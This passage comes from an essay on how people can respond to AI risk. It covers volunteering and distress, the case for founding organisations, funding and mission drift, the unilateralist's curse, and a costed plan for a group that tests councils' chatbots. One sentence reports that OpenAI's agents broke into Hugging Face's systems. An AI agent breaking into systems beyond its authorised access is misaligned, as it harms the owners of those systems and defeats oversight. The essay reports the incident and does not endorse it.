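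A climate volunteer may spend a few hours a week on the cause, but an AI safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities thinks about the danger all day and may share an office with people who expect a catastrophe. The researcher also has a salary, colleagues and regular results, which could give them a greater sense of control than most volunteers have. The climate studies are a poor guide to whether the constant exposure to the danger or the greater sense of control matters more.

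The news about AI also changes quickly. Many of the people who signed up to PauseAI's campaign after Jacob Coxon's warning had presumably become more frightened shortly before they joined. A survey comparing them with the general public a month later would probably have found them more distressed, but this would have been very little evidence about whether joining had helped them.

A campaign group could get better evidence by using a lottery. Suppose 400 people apply for 200 places in a volunteer programme that meets every week. The organisers could choose 200 at random, ask the others to wait six months, and measure everyone's wellbeing and distress about AI before and after. Both groups would have been about equally anxious and keen to help at the start, so self-selection couldn't explain a difference between them. The organisers would need to keep surveying people who dropped out, because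 they would be the most likely to have burnt out.

### Feeling better and having an effect

The lottery could show whether volunteering makes people feel better, but not whether it changes AI. People can easily confuse the two, partly because how effective they feel can depend on how they define success. Williams suggests that therapists help clients choose realistic measures of success, such as how much media coverage a group gets or how many others join in. This is sensible advice for someone in distress, because a person who counts only the end of climate change as success will always feel like a failure.

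How a campaign makes its volunteers feel is a bad measure of whether it works. Torchbearer Community's 140,000 messages to lawmakers may have given many volunteers a sense of achievement, whether or not any lawmaker changed a vote. Effective actions can also be unpleasant. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to promise never to criticise OpenAI may have helped to end such agreements, but the decision was probably stressful for him.

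Feeling powerless is an unreliable guide to what is worth doing, because work with a 1 in 277,000 chance of preventing a disaster can feel pointless and still be worthwhile. Feeling confident wouldn't raise that chance unless it led people to work harder or recruit others.

Distress can also be useful. Some activists in Thompson and colleagues' study said anger made them fight harder, so an activity that calmed them might lead them to do less. But people who are exhausted eventually stop. A volunteer who gives ten hours a week and burns out after six months contributes about 260 hours, while one who gives four hours a week for five years contributes 1,040 and will probably get to know the legislators. So even someone who cares only about changing AI has good reason to choose work they can sustain.

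## The case for building institutions and projects

People who want to keep working on AI for years usually need colleagues, and before long they need money too. Many of them end up either joining an organisation or starting one. The case for starting one goes roughly like this:

1. People can still influence some features of the AI transition, such as its timing, safeguards and ownership.
2. One person's act usually loses its effect quickly. An institution can last for years, combine different people's skills, and be ready when a crisis forces somebody to make a decision.
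3. Some useful institutions and projects don't exist, and nobody else is about to start them.
4. A careful founder is more likely to do good than harm.
5. So building has a higher expected value than resignation.

The first four claims are empirical. The evidence on inventions, company decisions and state laws supports the claim that some outcomes are still open. No general argument can settle whether a project is missing or whether it would do more good than harm, because both depend on the project. The conclusion also assumes that the benefit to other people is worth what the founder gives up.

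Lasting longer does not by itself make an organisation a better use of effort than a short campaign. Suppose a decision that outsiders could influence comes up in one year out of ten. A campaigner who works for a single year has a 10% chance of being there for it. An organisation with an 80% chance of surviving each further year lasts five years on average, so it would be there for an average of 0.5 such decisions. That is five times the campaigner's average, but it also takes five times as many years of work. The organisation is a better use of effort only if people who have prepared together can do much more when the decision comes than people who start from nothing.

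People who build institutions can sometimes influence the AI transition. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a small AI safety nonprofit. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Nobody could have recruited and trained such a team in the week after the break-in. Being prepared gave Redwood an opportunity but no authority, since OpenAI still chose its own investigators.

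### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine set out the most detailed programme for builders in *The Intelligence Curse*. They fear that people will lose influence as AI replaces their labour, and they propose to avert catastrophes, spread AI that makes people more productive, and democratise institutions.

Drago and Laine think defences against AI-assisted attacks have to come before wide access to powerful AI. Wide access prevents a few owners from controlling the economy, but it also gives terrorists better tools. After a large AI-assisted attack, frightened governments would probably take control of the technology, and Drago and Laine doubt they would give it back. Once defences are in place, wide access keeps people earning, which gives governments a reason to care about them while reformers strengthen democracy. Eventually few people may be able to compete with machines, and everyone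 else will depend on democratic institutions for a share of the wealth.

To avert catastrophes, Drago and Laine would protect the likely targets instead of restricting access to AI. Companies that make DNA to order would check what their customers are buying, and cities would monitor sewage for fast-spreading pathogens. Programmers would use AI to rewrite the old, insecure software that runs physical infrastructure. Governments would pay for much of this through crash programmes like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the American covid vaccines.

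To diffuse AI, they want companies to build tools that people direct and to make it cheap for small firms to adapt models to their own knowledge. They also want people to control their own data. If AI can process any information cheaply, the information itself will be scarce, so a small manufacturer that keeps its machine records private will still have something to sell. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

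The proposed democratic reforms include faster courts and legislatures, stricter rules on campaign money, and software that tracks which companies lobbied for a bill. A public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay citizens directly.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that tools for workers only buy time and may increase inequality by helping the most talented people most. In 2025 they expected people to have at least a few years. METR's trend at the time implied that AI was almost seven years away from doing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, though they thought breakthroughs could well shorten this. Agents have improved quickly since then, so there may be less time than they hoped.

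The order is also hard to enforce, because companies release models when they are ready to sell them, whether or not wastewater monitoring is in place. Campaigners for a slowdown can reasonably answer that this is why they want a pause. Drago and Laine object that an authority able to stop all AI training would be a dangerous concentration of power. The two sides disagree much less about the defences. Screening DNA orders would be useful to someone who wants a pause and to someone who wants AI to be widely available, so it is a relatively safe choice for a founder who isn't sure which side is right.

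### Scarce talent and countermarkets

Drago thinks builders can steer AI without relying on a government, partly through the scarce talent that AI companies compete for. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and he accepted only after the company added another $500 million. If a few hundred people like him chose to build something else, their employers would struggle to replace them.

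A small project can't outbid Meta for researchers, so its founders have to attract people who care about something besides money, and they have to do it before AI systems can do the research themselves.

The other lever is what Drago calls a countermarket, a market for remedies to the harms a technology causes. Fast food, for instance, increases demand for weight-loss drugs. Workshop Labs is counting on a similar market among people whose jobs AI threatens.

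Countermarkets work best when the person who is harmed can buy protection. For example, a translator can subscribe to a tool that makes her faster than her rivals. But a city's air filters or sewage monitoring protect everyone there, whether or not they paid, so each resident has a reason to let others pay. Countermarkets could therefore do a lot to spread the use of AI, but averting catastrophes will mostly have to be funded by taxes or donations.

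### Rebuilding everything

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that people will have to "rebuild all human institutions". He expects this to take more than a year or two, though less than the 40 years Americans took to distribute electricity well. He isn't confident that people will rebuild them well, and points to Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and their replacements horrible.

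A few anecdotes can't show that every institution needs rebuilding. But if Cowen is even partly right, somebody will redesign schools, charities and courts whether or not any particular reader helps, and those who take part will have more say. AI may also make institutions cheaper to build. Cowen mentions a think tank that wanted to hire one person to do, with AI agents, work that used to take a whole organization, though corporate lobbyists can hire such people too.

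A team at OpenAI is working on the related question of how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI is transformative. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) gives a personal view of the problem and starts from the same fear as Drago and Laine's, that rulers will stop answering to people whose labour they no longer need.

Ball trusts decentralisation less than Drago and Laine do, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others isn't free either. Ball wants a balance in which nobody can dominate everyone else. One idea specific enough for a small group to work on is a way to trace any high-stakes action by an AI system to a responsible person or organisation, while still letting people use AI anonymously for many purposes. OpenAI is one of the powers that would need balancing, so people outside the company should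 work on this too.

For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 386 technology experts how people could become more resilient to AI. Of these experts, 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient to the change, or not at all. More than 160 of them wrote essays, and most of these writers thought individual grit would not be enough and wanted institutions to lead. In *We need not focus so much on AI technology*, Marina Gorbis (2026) argues for focusing on the political, cultural and regulatory systems that govern AI.

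This is fairly weak support for building. The question, reproduced in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, asked what people must do right now to reinforce resilience, so it invited calls for action. Experts who want institutions to lead may also mean existing schools and governments, and see no need for new organisations.

### Acceptance, adaptation and refusal

Someone can expect AI to go badly, decide there is little they can do, and spend their time with their children. This acceptance is different from despair, and the argument for building doesn't show it is a mistake. People shouldn't start a project if the only ones open to them are unpromising or more likely to do harm than good. Acceptance is harder to defend when someone has a good opportunity and dismisses it only because success is unlikely.

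Personal adaptation is often sensible. Cowen says that even a horse trainer who learns to use AI will have a big advantage over other horse trainers. But part of that advantage disappears once every trainer has learned the same tools. Adaptation also doesn't change who owns the models. It can still be good preparation for building institutions and projects, since people who use AI every day are more likely to notice what is missing.

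Others would rather refuse AI. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication about protest movements, accuses companies of bluffing when they say that AI will benefit humanity and that nobody can stop it. On this view, the industry promotes some of the powerlessness people feel. Opponents of data centres have stopped projects that looked unstoppable. Refusal and building can also help each other, as when local Tea Party groups grew out of rallies. But a movement that only refuses will have little to offer a council that has already bought an AI system and wants to know whether it works.

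### Should you join something that already exists?

For most people, the main alternative to founding an organisation is joining an existing one. A new employee gets a salary, experienced colleagues and the benefit of an established reputation. A founder's counterfactual influence looks larger, because the organisation might not exist without them. But the people it hires would usually have done something useful elsewhere.

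Suppose each member of a new five-person group would do one unit of useful work a year if the group succeeded, or 0.8 units at an existing organisation. If those existing jobs would stay empty, the new group gives up four units for a chance at five, so it needs more than an 80% chance of success to be worth founding. If runner-ups who would otherwise have done nothing useful filled the jobs and did 0.6 units each, the loss would be only one unit, and any chance above 20% would be enough.

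The answer therefore depends on whether the field lacks people or jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started an AI safety organisation, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent. The training programme MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*. This drop fits Hobbhahn's argument, though it doesn't show how many rejected applicants could have done the work.

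The post, whose author helps run MATS, argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to founders. One experienced commenter replied that founding is very hard and that most people should work in the field first. A founder, unlike a junior researcher, has no supervisor to point out mistakes and may spend two years on the wrong problem before anyone notices.

### Death with dignity

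On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades, announced that his research institute, MIRI, would adopt a strategy of "Death with Dignity". Although the announcement's title was a joke, he seriously argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to control superintelligence, and that people should still try to improve the odds.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of trying whatever has the best chance. Yudkowsky's solution was to give them a goal they could achieve, which was to increase the logarithm of the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one point of dignity.

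On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as many dignity points as raising it from 33% to 50%. With 8 billion people alive, the first change saves 8 million lives on average and the second about 1.3 billion. Dignity points are therefore a poor way to compare how much good two projects do in different circumstances. They are meant to keep people working when the odds are terrible, and saving 8 million lives on average is a good reason to do that.

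*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects that the phrase "die with dignity" is depressing and offers an alternative from card games. A losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win, and the player acts as if one of them will come. Yudkowsky had warned that this kind of thinking can be dangerous, because people who assume one convenient thing to make their plan work tend to then assume another. A plan that needs five independent pieces of luck, each with a 50% chance, will work one time in 32. He also warned that despair doesn't justify reckless or unethical acts.

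All this is an argument against resignation, but it isn't a reason to found an organisation rather than do research or campaign. MIRI itself later put more of its effort into policy and public communication.

### Drifting from the purpose

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual departure from its founding purpose. OpenAI's change from a donor-funded non-profit into one of the world's largest companies is the best-known case in AI, but drift can happen without investors. Staff want to keep their jobs, donors prefer some projects to others, and managers focus on whatever they can count.

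MATS may be an example. A critic commented on the founders post that by the end of the programme, half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. The post's author replied that measures of participants' technical ability had consistently risen. Someone who had attended two cohorts, spaced four apart, thought the criticism was somewhat true, but that most of the later group were very concerned about the danger. All three could be right, since a programme that selects people for coding ability will probably get better coders and may get fewer people who care about the purpose of the work.

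Founders can reduce drift by writing down a purpose narrow enough to check and giving somebody outside the organisation the power to enforce it. But a fixed purpose can become obsolete. The American charity now called March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and turned to birth defects after a vaccine had largely solved the problem. That was a good decision and its leaders made it openly, so it should worry donors less than a change of purpose that nobody announces.

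### Who pays

Money is the most likely cause of drift, and much of the new money for AI safety comes from AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. One estimate put its charitable commitments, including a company fund, employees' pledges and matching gifts, at $156 billion. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the total had fallen to about $144 billion by the following Monday because the share price had dropped. The founders have separately promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the offering price, but those pledges aren't legally binding.

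Most of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI, and much of it will arrive slowly. Even so, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the $144 billion by more than four times the AI safety field's estimated annual budget. An evaluator with donors like these might reduce its own funding by publishing a finding that lowers the share price.

Four donors who all hold Anthropic shares could run short of money at the same time, so the usual advice to have several funders may not be enough. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. A founder who wants independence needs some income that doesn't depend on the price of AI shares, plus enough savings to survive losing the largest donor.

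Some company-linked money comes with few conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The nonprofits can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. This works well for a food bank, but it would be much less suitable for a group that evaluates OpenAI's products.

### Copying and backfiring

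New organisations often duplicate old ones. One commenter on the founders post advises against starting a fifth company that evaluates models, and suggests looking for a neglected problem instead. Another points out that an ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether it is useful, while an AI safety nonprofit gets most of its feedback from funders, AI companies and peers. All three groups may favour work that resembles what already exists.

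Some duplication is useful. If testers work independently and each finds 60% of a model's flaws, two will together find 84%, three about 94% and four about 97%. The fourth adds less than four percentage points, and even less if all four use the same methods. A founder who wants to start a fifth testing group should therefore have a method that the others don't.

Building institutions and projects can also speed up the AI development they were meant to restrain. A critic responded to the founders post's praise of founders by naming the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and Mechanize as central examples. Someone who helped recruit people to AI safety through workshops between 2018 and 2020 said the most obvious result was that one participant went to OpenAI to make its models more capable. The participant had seemed uninterested but became convinced, and left an unrelated job a few months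 later. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

*AI safety undervalues founders* suggests that if growth lowers the quality of the field, funders could slow it by giving less money and setting stricter standards for grants. This could limit future recruitment, but it wouldn't bring back people who have already learned the skills and left for a frontier company. It is better to ask before starting a project what an AI company could do with its results and trainees. A programme that trains people to build better AI agents is riskier than one that trains them to inspect a hospital's AI contracts.

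### When the most optimistic person acts

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everyone has good intentions. If several people can each take a risky step alone, and each relies on their own judgement, the step will happen too often, because only one of them needs to overestimate its benefits.

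Suppose five groups have each found the same way to break the safeguards on an AI model, and publishing it would do one unit of harm. Each group estimates the effect, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would help. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 58%, and with ten groups it would be 82%. If the five agreed to publish only if a majority favoured it, the chance would fall to about 3%.

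Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without everyone's consent is better than this principle suggests. Whistleblowers are an example, since a company's managers would usually vote against being exposed. Deferring to the majority helps when people make independent mistakes, but not when most of them share an interest in keeping quiet.

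According to a discussion of *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the people in the original model don't learn from one another's behaviour. Real founders can learn from what others have chosen not to do. If four capable groups have considered an idea and left it alone, that is some evidence against it, but a fifth group can ask them why, since they may know of a danger or may just have been busy.

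### Institutions that last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 stopped villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers were still enforcing it more than four centuries later.

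In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements with failed ones, which helps avoid survivorship bias. She identified eight principles that the long-lasting ones tended to follow. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence supported the principles fairly well. The table applies the principles to a group that tests AI tools for local councils.

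| Ostrom's principle | What the testing group could do |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State which tools it tests and who can ask for a test |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Use different tests for a housing office and a library |
| A say for the people affected | Let residents and council staff help decide what counts as a serious error |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Let councils, but not suppliers, replace the testers |
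| Penalties that start small | Warn a supplier privately before naming it in public |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Have an outsider recheck any result that a supplier contests |
| Freedom to organise | Ask councils for contracts that let them share results |
| Small bodies within larger ones | Pass serious problems on to a national regulator |

Ostrom's villagers could see one another's cows, and their families expected to share the same pasture for generations. Councils can't easily see inside a supplier's model, and the supplier may replace it next month, so a group following these principles would still need technical skill and regular retesting. The principles are most useful as a list of things founders tend to forget, such as how to handle a supplier who disputes a result.

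### Five people who test AI for councils

Suppose five people want to start this group in Britain. Two can test software, one has bought it for a council, one knows data protection law, and one will manage the money and talk to residents. They expect to spend £450,000 a year on salaries, overheads and computing.

They have some reason to think the need is real. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling landlords that they could reject tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take workers' tips. Both are illegal there. More cities will soon buy such tools, partly because the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation are spending $50 million to help cities use frontier AI in public services.

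The five founders spend their first month phoning 30 councils to ask what AI they use, who has tested it and when each contract ends, because one bad chatbot in New York doesn't show that British councils need new testers. If most councils already have someone competent to test their tools, the project has failed and the founders should stop, having spent about £37,500.

The user needs to be a named contract manager who must decide by a certain date whether to renew, change or cancel a contract. "Local government" is too vague. The group agrees to deliver its report six weeks before that date and asks the manager in advance which results would change the decision. If none would, the group tests another council's tool.

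To test a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, the group collects 200 real questions from residents, and experienced staff write the correct answers. If the chatbot gets ten wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but with only 200 questions the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The group also asks the council's telephone staff the same questions. If the staff get 8% wrong, the chatbot may be an improvement, and the group should say so in its report.

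The report would need to describe a perfect score carefully too. If the chatbot made no errors in 200 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a council that receives 50,000 questions a year could give residents up to 750 wrong answers. If councillors treated the report as a guarantee, it could do more harm than having no report.

The group can do 20 tests a year at £22,500 each. A test pays for itself if it has a one-in-ten chance of saving a council £225,000, before counting any benefit to residents. Each council pays £3,000, which covers little of the cost but shows that the council wants the result enough to pay for it. Foundations provide the rest, with no more than 30% from any one foundation, and the group takes no money from AI companies or their foundations.

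Suppliers will soon offer to pay for private tests, probably at a much higher price. The founders should decide how to answer before the first offer arrives.

The group could use a lottery to find out whether the project is failing. If 40 councils apply, it picks 20 at random to test in the first year and asks the others to wait. At the end of the year, it counts how many councils in each set have changed or cancelled a contract because of a fault in the tool. This would be better evidence than the number of reports, since a council can welcome a report and still renew the contract unchanged.

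If ten of the tested councils and three of the others had done so, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would be about 4%. If the figures were six and three, the probability would be about 45%, and the group would have learned very little. The group therefore announces before the lottery that it will close if the gap is smaller than five councils. This rule might close a group that was doing some good, but £450,000 a year is a lot to spend on an effect too small to notice.

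Even if the project succeeded completely, it would barely affect the next frontier model. It would mostly protect residents who might otherwise lose a benefit or break a law because of a wrong answer. It could influence suppliers a little if enough councils refused to buy tools that failed the tests. It would become an institution if councils wrote independent testing into their purchasing rules, so that the tests continued after the founders left.

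The group might also discover a flaw that lets an outsider read residents' private records at every council using the same tool. Publishing it at once could expose thousands of people, so here the testers shouldn't rely on their own judgement. They would first tell the supplier and the data protection regulator, and agree on a publication date so that the supplier couldn't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

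The founders raise money for two years and put the closing date in their first grant application. The group continues past that date only if the lottery showed a large enough effect and councils agree to pay at least half the cost. It also closes if a national body takes over the work and does it well, which would be a success. When it closes, the group publishes its questions and methods so that councils can run the tests themselves, and returns any remaining money.
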